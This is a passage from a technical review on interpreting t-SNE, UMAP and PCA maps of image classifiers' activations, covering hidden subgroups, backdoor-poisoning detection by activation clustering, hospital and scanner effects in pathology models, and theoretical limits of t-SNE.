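Training with labels gave no advantage here. DINOv3, which was trained without labels, averaged 0.817 across all the methods tested. BioCLIP 2, trained specifically on labelled images of living things, and two general models trained on captioned images scored between 0.597 and 0.652. The choice of mapping method mattered even more. t-SNE averaged 0.737 and UMAP 0.729, but PCA averaged only 0.372, which is unsurprising because it had to separate 30 species with two components.

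The mistakes were mostly between species that look alike. Wolves shared clusters with black-backed jackals, and sun bears with American black bears. The takahē, a large flightless bird from New Zealand, shared clusters with its close relative the Australasian swamphen; on average, only 58% of the images in a takahē's cluster were takahē. This suggests the clusters follow visual similarity, and match the species labels where species look different.

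Other kinds of similarity can produce the same match. All the images of yellow-eyed penguins came from three camera locations, so their cluster could partly reflect the setting, despite the cropping. Markoff and colleagues also caution that an algorithm run on t-SNE coordinates responds partly to the projection as well as to the original activations. Their score of 0.943 therefore depends on both the model and the t-SNE map.

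Maps also differ between models trained without labels. *Temporal vs. Spatial* (2025) used clips of human actions to compare DINOv3 with V-JEPA2, a model trained on video. DINOv3's map had well-separated clusters, especially for actions with a distinctive pose, such as diving. V-JEPA2's map had smoother transitions between related actions.

A t-SNE map may agree with a classifier's overall accuracy but not with its accuracy on individual classes. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) applied DINOv3 to radar images of vehicles, then adapted it using ordinary photographs. After the adaptation, accuracy was higher and the clusters on the t-SNE map were more separated. But the accuracy for each kind of vehicle didn't always match how separate it looked on the map, which the paper describes as an important limitation of the visualisation.

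## What does it mean when one class splits into several clusters?

When one class splits into several clusters on the map, it often contains different kinds of image. The labels don't distinguish these kinds, so the researcher has to look at images from each cluster to find the difference. However, t-SNE can also split a class whose activations form one continuous group in the layer.

### Dark digits and light digits

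Rauber and colleagues found a clear case in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On the map of their convolutional network's last hidden layer, each of the ten digits formed two clusters. The plain network's map showed the same pattern less distinctly. They inspected the images and found that one cluster for each digit contained dark digits on light backgrounds, and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. They knew of no earlier report of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

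t-SNE is unlikely to have produced this split by itself. It had no information about which digits were dark, yet the same division appeared in all ten classes. There is also evidence that doesn't depend on where t-SNE put the dots. Rauber and colleagues picked a neuron that was good at distinguishing 3s from other digits and coloured each dot by that neuron's activation. The neuron responded to one of the two clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. It also responded strongly to a 5 on a light background that looked rather like a 3.

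Knowing what the clusters contained made some errors easier to explain. One misclassified 9 lay near the cluster of dark 2s on light backgrounds. The photograph had a dark border to the right of the digit that could be mistaken for part of a badly formed 2.

### Removing the difference

Rauber and colleagues suspected that the networks were spending effort on a distinction that didn't matter for the task. To test this, they converted every image to greyscale, blurred it slightly and applied the Sobel operator, a filter that detects edges. At each pixel, the operator estimates how steeply the brightness changes horizontally, $G_x$, and vertically, $G_y$, and outputs

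$$G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$$

Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of both slopes but leaves their squares unchanged, so a dark 3 on a light background and its exact negative give the same filtered picture, a bright outline of a 3.

They then trained both kinds of network again on the filtered images. The double clusters disappeared from both maps, and accuracy rose.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra test images correct | Rise in neighbourhood hit |
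|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (multilayer perceptron) | 77.38% | 81.34% | 1,030 | 9.06 points |
| Convolutional | 93.76% | 94.41% | 169 | 1.43 points |

The result supports this interpretation of the map, because the filter would probably not have removed the split if it had come from something else, such as the width of the digits. The experiment also shows that a map can help identify a useful change to the data.

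The reason for the higher accuracy is less certain, because besides removing the difference between dark and light digits, the filter discarded colour, smoothed out fine noise and suppressed gradual changes in lighting, any of which might have helped. Rauber and colleagues mention that other researchers had already improved results on SVHN with local contrast normalisation, which evens out brightness and contrast within small regions. A more selective test would be to train one network on images that were only converted to greyscale and blurred, and another on the original images together with their negatives. If the first network improved as much as the one trained on filtered images, removing the difference between dark and light digits would not explain the improvement. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would show whether 0.65 points is more than the usual variation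 between runs.

The convolutional network had the more distinct double clusters but gained much less, so a conspicuous split doesn't necessarily hurt performance much. Rauber and colleagues suggest that it gained less because it had less room for improvement and because convolutional layers can learn operations much like the Sobel filter from the data.

### Two kinds of bag

A split in one layer may disappear in a later one. In the Fashion-MNIST network that Hoyt and Owen mapped layer by layer, the test images of bags formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49 of 177. One cluster contained purses whose handle stands well above the bag. The other contained clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose strap lies close to the bag. The clusters had joined by about layer 91, and by layer 163 or 173 they appeared to have merged.

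Merging the clusters did no obvious harm, since the network classified 983 of the 1,000 test bags correctly. Nothing in the training rewarded it for distinguishing a purse from a clutch. But Hoyt and Owen couldn't explain why the clusters merged so late in the network.

They also checked the layers without t-SNE, by drawing a histogram of each class's positions along the direction in which that class varied most. The histogram for bags had two clear peaks by layer 27. In the last layer they examined, the peaks nearly touched, but the images at the two ends were still of very different kinds. The difference had shrunk but not disappeared, even though the t-SNE map showed a single cluster.

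Sandals are a stronger reason to be cautious about relying on the map. Their histogram had two peaks in the middle layers, with flat sandals at one end and high-heeled ones at the other, but the t-SNE maps never showed two clear groups. The histogram for trousers had only one peak in every layer. A class that forms a single cluster on the map may therefore still contain distinct kinds of image.

### Recovering labels that the network never received

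Yang and colleagues tested how much of this hidden structure survives training that works strongly against it. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, continuing well after it stopped making errors on the training images. Neural collapse occurred by the standard measures, and a PCA map of all the training images showed five clusters.

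When t-SNE was run on one merged class at a time, most of the images fell into two clusters that matched the original classes. The two clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs. Distances in the full layer agreed with the maps. Two airplanes were closer together on average than an airplane and a dog, even though both pairs had the same training label.

The researchers measured how much of the original labelling they could recover. For each merged class, they ran t-SNE on the penultimate activations and split the map into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. This gave ten unlabelled groups. They trained a linear probe on the full activations to predict these groups, matched the groups to the original classes for the best score, and tested the probe on the CIFAR-10 test set. The probe was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the clusters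 had been unrelated to the original classes, accuracy would have been close to 50%, because even a perfect five-way classifier leaves two possible original classes for each image.

One possible reason the bags merged while the airplanes and dogs stayed apart is that purses and clutches are far more alike. Yang and colleagues found support for this in CIFAR-100, a similar collection whose creators sorted its 100 classes into 20 groups of related things. After they trained a classifier on the 20 groups, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped on the map but stood apart from buses, trains and pickup trucks. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When they instead merged the 100 classes at random, the original classes separated much better.

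The way the maps were drawn also matters. Hoyt and Owen put all ten classes on one map, while Yang and colleagues mapped each merged class separately. The histogram of bags still had two peaks in the last layer, so the results of the two studies agree that a shared label draws different kinds of image together but can leave a small, orderly difference between them. Yang and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified case, a network with one hidden layer trained on four groups of points with two labels.

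In the same experiments, this structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in a VGG network, and it depended on the learning rate and weight decay. During training, the activations first formed ten clusters that followed the content of the images, and the five merged labels became dominant only later.

In a reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues showed that labels can also create a split. They randomly gave each training image in a CIFAR-10 class one of two labels for that class. Early in training there were ten clusters, but the network later began to split each class in two, although the halves had no meaningful difference. This is a reason to check whether a split on a map of training images also appears with held-out images.

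### How k-means divides a class

Judging clusters by eye is slow and subjective, so researchers often use k-means to draw the boundaries. The user chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert x_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of points in cluster $c$, and $\mu_c$ is their average. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, for example $k$ points picked at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total, but the result may not be the best possible division. Software therefore usually tries several starting positions and keeps the division with the lowest total.

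k-means can run on the two map coordinates, where it inherits any distortion of the map, on a few dozen components or on the full activation vectors.

K-means always returns $k$ clusters, even if the points form a single even cloud, and it can fail to separate a small group that is clearly distinct. Suppose 1,000 images are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and another 10 images sit at 15. A person would pick out the 10 images as a separate group, but that division has a total squared distance to the cluster centers of about 8,300. Cutting the large group in half and adding the 10 images to the nearer half reduces the total to about 2,600. Because k-means minimizes this total, with $k = 2$ it splits the large group instead of separating the small one.

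The silhouette score helps to judge whether a division fits. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of a division is the average over all images. An image with $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 8$ scores 0.75. If $b_i$ is only 2.2, the score is 0.09, which means that the image would fit almost as well in the other cluster. Researchers often try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest score.

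### Finding subgroups on which a model fails

A classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on one kind of image within a class. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, looked for such subgroups by clustering activations. In their Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the water birds appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land. A standard network was 97.3% accurate overall but only 63.3% on its worst combination of bird and background. Another task was to tell whether the person in a photograph was blond. Only 6% of the blond people were men. Accuracy was 95.7% overall but 40.3% on the worst subgroup.

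Such subgroups are likely to show up in the penultimate layer. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of activations there, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a large gap in accuracy implies that the activations differ. Subgroups can also separate without any gap in accuracy, as Yang and colleagues found.

Sohoni and colleagues reduced the activations of each class with UMAP and then clustered them. Ordinary k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these clusters were frequently the subgroups with the most errors. So the researchers chose $k$ by silhouette score, split the clusters further to find small groups, and discarded splits that looked spurious. The next table compares four subgroups with the cluster that best matched each one.

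| Subgroup | Share of its class | Share of the matching cluster | Part of the subgroup in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |

The clusters captured most of the rare subgroups but also included many other images. Only about one in seven images in the "blond men" cluster showed a blond man, so someone browsing a few of them could easily miss the pattern.

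Even so, the clusters were a useful warning of poor accuracy on some subgroups. The network's accuracy on its worst cluster was 76.8% for birds and 56.7% for faces. Both figures overestimate accuracy on the worst true subgroup, but by much less than overall accuracy does. When the researchers trained a new network to do well on its worst cluster, accuracy on the worst true subgroup rose from 63.3% to 76.2% for birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for faces, while overall accuracy fell by one or two points. Training with the true subgroup labels instead raised the figure for faces to 89.3%. Using clusters from a different network, trained beforehand on a very large image collection, raised it to 87.3%, but those clusters worked less well than the original ones on the other datasets.

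The most practical example is a network trained to separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign photographs contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise. The network scored 0.957 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.922 when the images with patches were excluded. In 70% of the training runs, the benign images without a patch split again. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the others. The network scored only 0.875 on the biopsy cases. Retraining with the clusters didn't improve these scores, so the benefit here was in finding the problem.

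### Finding poisoned training images

A class can also split because someone has tampered with the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds images that contain a mark, called a trigger, and gives them a wrong label. For example, the attacker might add images of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limits. The trained network then classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a note as a speed limit.

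In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed a way to find the added images without any trusted data. They reasoned that a real speed limit sign and a poisoned stop sign get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image and grouped them by label. For each label, they reduced each activation vector to ten numbers with a method related to PCA, then ran k-means with $k = 2$.

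With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, worse than calling every image clean, which would have been 90% accurate. On traffic signs, clustering the activations was 100% accurate.

Since k-means splits clean classes too, Chen and colleagues needed a way to tell a suspicious split from a harmless one. They tried three checks:

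- **Relative size.** With 15% of a class poisoned, k-means usually produced clusters of about 85% and 15%. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70% and 30%.
- **Silhouette score.** Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.13 and clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated them all.
- **Retraining.** They removed a cluster, trained a new network without it and let that network classify the removed images. Clean images mostly got their given label back, while poisoned ones mostly got the label of the class they had really come from. For each cluster, they divided the number of images that got their given label by the number that got the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

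Retraining was the most reliable check, but it took the most compute. A person can check more quickly by viewing the images in each cluster side by side, which makes a cluster of stop signs with sticky notes easy to spot.

Chen and colleagues tested whether natural subgroups within a class would defeat the method. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s of MNIST into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. k-means still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, instead of dividing the class by digit. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the network had to distinguish 4s, 5s and 6s from the merged class, but not 7s from 8s. This fits the results on merged labels, where natural differences within a class survived but were small compared with the differences that training required.

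These experiments used small networks and simple triggers, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that poisoned images do not always separate from clean ones in the activations.

### Grouping by hospital or scanner

In medical imaging, clusters often correspond to where the images were made. To examine tissue for cancer, laboratories cut it into thin slices, stain them and scan them, each in a slightly different way. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge numbers of these scans, usually without diagnostic labels. Other researchers then use the models' activations to build diagnostic tools.

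de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, mapped ten of these models with t-SNE, using 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five medical centres. They coloured each map twice, once by cancer type and once by centre. Most maps showed clearer groups by centre. For a model called Phikon-v2, the position of a dot was enough to identify the centre almost perfectly. A linear classifier on the full activations confirmed this, with 99.3% accuracy for the centre and 83% for the type of cancer.

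They also counted the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in the full activations and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 had 0.74. The grouping also affected diagnosis. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the same centre as the image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

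Kömen, de Jong and colleagues found the same problem, to some degree, in all 20 models they tested for *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the hospital a sample came from could be predicted from the models' activations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a diagnostic model built on such activations labelled a clearly malignant sample as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. In the t-SNE maps, Phikon-v2's activations divided first by hospital, whereas Virchow2's divided first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital.

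A model can represent both the hospital and the disease, and the map mainly shows which has the larger effect on distances. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured whether each image was closer to images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals or to images with a different diagnosis from its own hospital. In lymph node samples from breast cancer patients, 20 models each distinguished tumour from normal tissue with at least 92% accuracy. Yet 9% to 99% of images, depending on the model, were at least as close to images with a different diagnosis from their own hospital as to images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals. A general model trained on everyday photographs could also identify the hospital with 91% accuracy, so the differences between hospitals are detectable without training in pathology.

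Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so a split by hospital doesn't establish the cause. Scanning the same tissue on several machines is a better test. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) did this and found that UMAP maps grouped the samples by scanner, not by specimen. One model, UNI, looked unaffected on its map, but its predictions also varied between scanners.

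In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the scanner matters. They drew a PCA map of Phikon-v2's activations for samples from five Dutch hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their images formed a single cloud. The other two each used a different scanner, and their images formed separate clusters.

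The researchers, who work for a company that develops such models, then trained the model further to make it less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning. To measure the effect, they ran k-means on the full activations and compared the clusters with the known labels using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

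| Phikon-v2 | Match with hospital | Match with tumour or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After further training | 0.01 | 0.67 |

None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the extra training. This experiment resembles the one with the edge filter for house numbers, except that it changed the network instead of the test images. Performance on other tasks improved too. Across ten models that received the same treatment, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The activations may still contain information about the hospital, since the index shows only that the main clusters no longer correspond to hospitals.

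Correcting the activations takes less computation than changing the model. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) studied 11 models on images of blood cells from four scanners. For every model, a linear classifier identified the scanner with at least 99% accuracy, even when each scanner's images had the same mix of cell types. The results suggest that much of the difference between scanners is a constant shift, with roughly the same vector added to the activations for every image from a given scanner. Subtracting each scanner's average activation vector removes such a shift if the scanners recorded a similar mix of cells. If one scanner had recorded mostly diseased cells, the subtraction would also remove part of the disease signal. In tissue images, Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training reduced the risk of diagnostic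 errors but did not eliminate it.

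## Does a clear gap on the map mean a clear gap in the activations?

A clear gap on the map does not reliably mean a clear gap in the activations. t-SNE usually separates activations that form compact, well-separated groups, and mathematicians have proved that it does so for some kinds of data. But it can also draw two compact, separate clusters from activation vectors that are all nearly the same distance apart. Less often, it draws a single cluster from data with two real groups.

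### When real groups come out separated

An early proof came from Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*. It concerns early exaggeration, the opening phase of t-SNE, in which the software multiplies all the attractions by a constant factor $\alpha$. The proof starts from the neighbour probabilities $p_{ij}$ instead of the distances, and makes three assumptions:

- Any two images in the same group of $m$ images have $p_{ij} \geq 1/(10nm)$. This is about a tenth of what they would have if every image spread its neighbour probability evenly over its own group.
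- For each image, the sum of its $p_{ij}$ within its group, multiplied by $\alpha$ and by the step size $h$, lies between 0.01 and 0.9.
- All the dots start very close to the centre of the map, with coordinates between −0.01 and 0.01.

Each group then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter on the map is at most a constant times

$$h\left(\alpha \sum_{j \text{ in other groups}} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

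The less neighbour probability an image gives to other groups, the tighter its own group becomes.

Shrinking alone doesn't guarantee a gap, because two groups could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered that extremely unlikely with a random start. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) supplied the missing step in the argument by tracking the centre of each group. Random starting positions put the centres slightly apart, and each centre moves so little per iteration that they stay apart while the groups shrink.

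Their conditions use a typical squared distance $b$ for each group and a number $\gamma$ that sets how much distances may vary. Within a group, every squared distance must be at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each image must have at least 51% of its group within a squared distance of $b$. Between two groups, every squared distance must be at least $(1 + \gamma\log n)$ times the larger $b$, where $n$ is the number of images. For 10,000 images and $\gamma = 0.1$, the minimum squared distances are $0.91b$ within a group and $1.92$ times the larger $b$ between groups. If these conditions hold, then with a probability of at least 99%, any two dots from the same group are at most half as far from each other as from any dot in another group.

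Few maps of a classifier's activations fully meet these conditions. Two nearly identical photographs of the same dog would violate the lower limit on distances within a group. The number of groups also has to be well below $n^{1/5}$, so ten classes would need more than 100,000 images. For two groups and 10,000 images, the exaggeration factor would have to be well above 3,700, while current software typically uses 12. The theorem also assumes a perplexity close to the size of the groups, but people often map classes of 1,000 images with a perplexity of 30. Bergam and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Zhirong Yang and others, who found that t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in some real datasets even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets didn't meet the conditions either.

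The theorem still helps show how small a separation t-SNE can pick up. Suppose each group is a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE separates the groups if their centres are roughly $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. That distance is much smaller than the radius of each cloud, which is about $\sqrt{d}$.

In a rough calculation for 512 dimensions, the squared distance between two images in the same group averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. If the groups' centres are 16 apart, the squared distance between images in different groups is larger by $16^2 = 256$ on average. That difference is four standard deviations, enough for an image's nearest neighbours to come almost entirely from its own group. Yet the average distance is about 32 within a group and 36 between groups. A map with two separate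 clusters would show the right number of groups, but the gap between them would suggest a much larger separation than this.

### Why adding a constant changes nothing

t-SNE can't show how large the separation is because its first step discards that information. The probability that image $i$ draws image $j$ as a neighbour is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)$. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance gives

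$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The first factor on the right is the same for all of image $i$'s neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides the weights by their sum. Because the perplexity depends only on the resulting probabilities, the search for the width $\sigma_i$ ends at the same value as before.

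If an image has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, t-SNE with a width of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Squared distances of 101 and 104 give the same probabilities, because both weights shrink by a factor of $e^{50}$. But the second neighbour is now only 1.5% farther away than the first (10.20 compared with 10.05), when before it was twice as far.

We can construct data with such a shift by giving each image its own extra coordinate, which equals $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that image and zero for all others. Any two images then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance. Something similar happens in a layer if every image has many features that no other image shares.

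### The same map from separated and barely separated data

Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that a map reveals little about how strong a clustering is. They measured strength with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact clusters that are far apart and near 0 for clusters with almost no separation.

Their first theorem proves that for any clustered dataset and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is only $\epsilon$ times as high but whose possible t-SNE maps are exactly the same at every perplexity. They call this second dataset an impostor. The possible maps include every layout where the forces on the dots balance, so running t-SNE more often or for longer would not distinguish the two datasets.

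In the most extreme case, half of the images sit at one point and the other half sit at a second point, at distance 1 from the first. The table shows what happens when we add a constant to all the squared distances.

| Added constant | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 0.05 |
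| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 |

In all four cases, the same map has the lowest possible loss. It consists of two single points with a gap between them, so its silhouette score is 1.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers each. The maps of the two datasets were nearly impossible to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker in the data itself. They kept the order of the distances between cells, so each cell still had the same nearest neighbours in the same order.

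The theorem proves that such data exist, but not how often activations resemble them. An exact shift of $n$ images requires $n-1$ dimensions, so a penultimate layer of 512 neurons has too few for several thousand images. Neural collapse also pulls the images of each class together, which raises the silhouette score of the layer itself. Exaggerated gaps are probably a bigger problem in wide early layers and in networks that show little collapse.

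### When the constant is noise

Discarding a constant can also make a map better, because independent noise in hundreds of neurons adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely ignores that amount.

The two groups in 512 dimensions, for example, differ only along the direction from one centre to the other, and the remaining 511 dimensions contain only noise. The silhouette score is about 0.11 in the full space but about 0.93 along the one useful direction. A flat boundary halfway between the centres would be eight standard deviations from each, so a linear probe would make almost no mistakes. The map exaggerates the distances here, but it correctly suggests that a classifier could easily tell the groups apart.

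Bergam and colleagues tested this with two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As they added dimensions, the distances between points became nearly equal, while the t-SNE map stayed much the same. They acknowledge that t-SNE may help to filter out noise, since its map doesn't change when the same amount is added to every distance. But real noise adds only roughly the same amount to each pair, so the filtering has limits. If one neuron in a layer distinguishes cats from dogs and 100 others vary at random, t-SNE would still mix the two classes.

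The map can't show whether the discarded constant was noise. It might come from pose, background and lighting, which differ between photographs and may matter for some other task. Two cats could then differ almost as much as a cat and a dog, even if the map shows two compact islands.

### Near-identical data, different maps

Bergam and colleagues also prove that nearly identical datasets can produce very different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE could produce for $n$ images, there are two datasets that produce them in which the squared distance between each pair of images differs by less than any tolerance you choose. The proof again uses a shift. Adding a large constant to all squared distances in a dataset and then rescaling brings every distance close to 1 without changing the map. Doing this to both datasets makes them nearly identical.

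In one demonstration, researchers started with 200 points that were all exactly one unit apart. They changed the distances by no more than 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps. They had designed the changes to produce particular maps, which random errors of the same size wouldn't normally do. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small differences can have a large effect on the map.

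They also found that a single extra point can hide real groups. They drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed.

This happens because points in high dimensions tend to be closer to their average than to each other. With 2,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, two points from the same group are about $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ apart, but each is about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the average. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up a large share of their neighbour probability. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. For a perplexity of 1, the researchers proved that one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from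 one with a score of 0.

Real data seem harder to disrupt. The researchers took 2,225 BBC news articles, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers, and added 220 specially constructed points. The added points could halve the silhouette score of the five news topics on the map. Collections of photographs are unlikely to contain many such points by accident. Still, the lack of a gap on a t-SNE map is weak evidence that a layer doesn't separate two classes.

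Running PCA before t-SNE doesn't solve the problem. PCA removes part of the variation that a shift adds, so the invariance is no longer exact. But in tests with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

UMAP has related weaknesses. Its map of the blood-cell impostor looked much like its map of the real cells, except that the clusters were in different positions. It was also unstable when points were nearly equal distances apart. Adding a single point disrupted the map less than with t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

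### Could a better method avoid this?

Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) studied how many dimensions a faithful map needs, regardless of the method used to draw it. They treated a dataset as a graph, in which lines join neighbouring points. A map preserves the graph if neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart, where $\alpha$ now sets the required separation.

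They proved that for nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $\log n$. The same is true of typical graphs with pronounced clusters. So with enough points, a flat map of nearly any such graph must misplace some neighbours.

This result has limited bearing on ordinary maps. For typical graphs in which each of 10,000 images has 30 neighbours, with $\alpha = 1$, the formula in the proof gives a minimum dimension of about 1.6, where a plane counts as 3. The formula rules out a faithful flat map only above roughly ten million images. The neighbourhoods of real photographs are also far from random. The losses that de Bodt and colleagues measured on real datasets are more useful in practice. Even t-SNE lost more than half of each point's nearest neighbours in their tests.

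### Sizes, distances and clumps

Some features of a t-SNE map, such as cluster size, are best ignored unless other evidence supports them. Cluster size is unreliable because t-SNE expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows how a map can confuse readers when one group lies inside another. Both groups in its example had 75 points in 50 dimensions and the same centre, but one was 50 times more tightly packed. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly showed the small group inside the large one, but made the small group much too big. At a perplexity of 50, the outer points formed a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure in the data. In an image classifier, a class of near-identical product photographs inside a more varied class might produce a similar map.

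Distances between clusters are nearly as unreliable, because the perplexity needed to show them depends on the number of points in each cluster. Classes in real datasets often differ in size, so there may be no single perplexity that suits them all. Starting t-SNE from a PCA map makes the large-scale layout more faithful, but the distances still need checking. If the map places the cat cluster closer to the dog cluster than to the truck cluster, that alone is poor evidence that the activations are arranged the same way, even though the arrangement makes sense.

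Small clumps in a t-SNE map made at low perplexity often don't correspond to clusters in the data. The same guide shows maps of 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map appeared to contain dramatic clusters. At 30, the points were spread evenly, which is quite accurate, because points in such a cloud lie close to the surface of a sphere and are roughly equally spaced. Someone who tried several settings and kept the most interesting map would have seen clusters that weren't in the data.

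When clusters look pinched into thin lines or single points, t-SNE has usually stopped too early. No fixed number of steps is enough for every dataset, so the run should continue until the layout stops changing.

### How common is misreading?

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on tools for exploring data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They listed seven tasks people use such maps for and judged from earlier experiments which methods suited each task.

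They considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters or how well classes are separated. For those four tasks, they recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that tries to preserve distances. Bergam and colleagues dispute that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers.

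Most papers that looked for neighbours, clusters or outliers used a suitable method. Suitable choices were much less common for other tasks, because many researchers used t-SNE or UMAP for those too. In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice. One paper justified t-SNE as stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is why different starting points can lead to different maps. Researchers continued to choose unsuitable methods after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP had appeared.

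To find out why, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who often use these methods and eight who study them. Several users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", which suggests that reviewers rarely question them. The team mainly blames a lack of knowledge about the methods and thinks more warnings in academic papers won't help much.

The survey's verdicts are fairly coarse because they depend only on the method and the task. Almost none of the papers reported settings such as perplexity, so a careful t-SNE map initialized with PCA gets the same verdict as a careless one. The advice to judge class separation with PCA also works badly for many classifiers, because a PCA map of a layer with many collapsed classes can put classes on the same spot when their activations are far apart. Measuring separation in the activations themselves is sounder than switching from one two-dimensional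 map to another.

### Are the maps still worth drawing?

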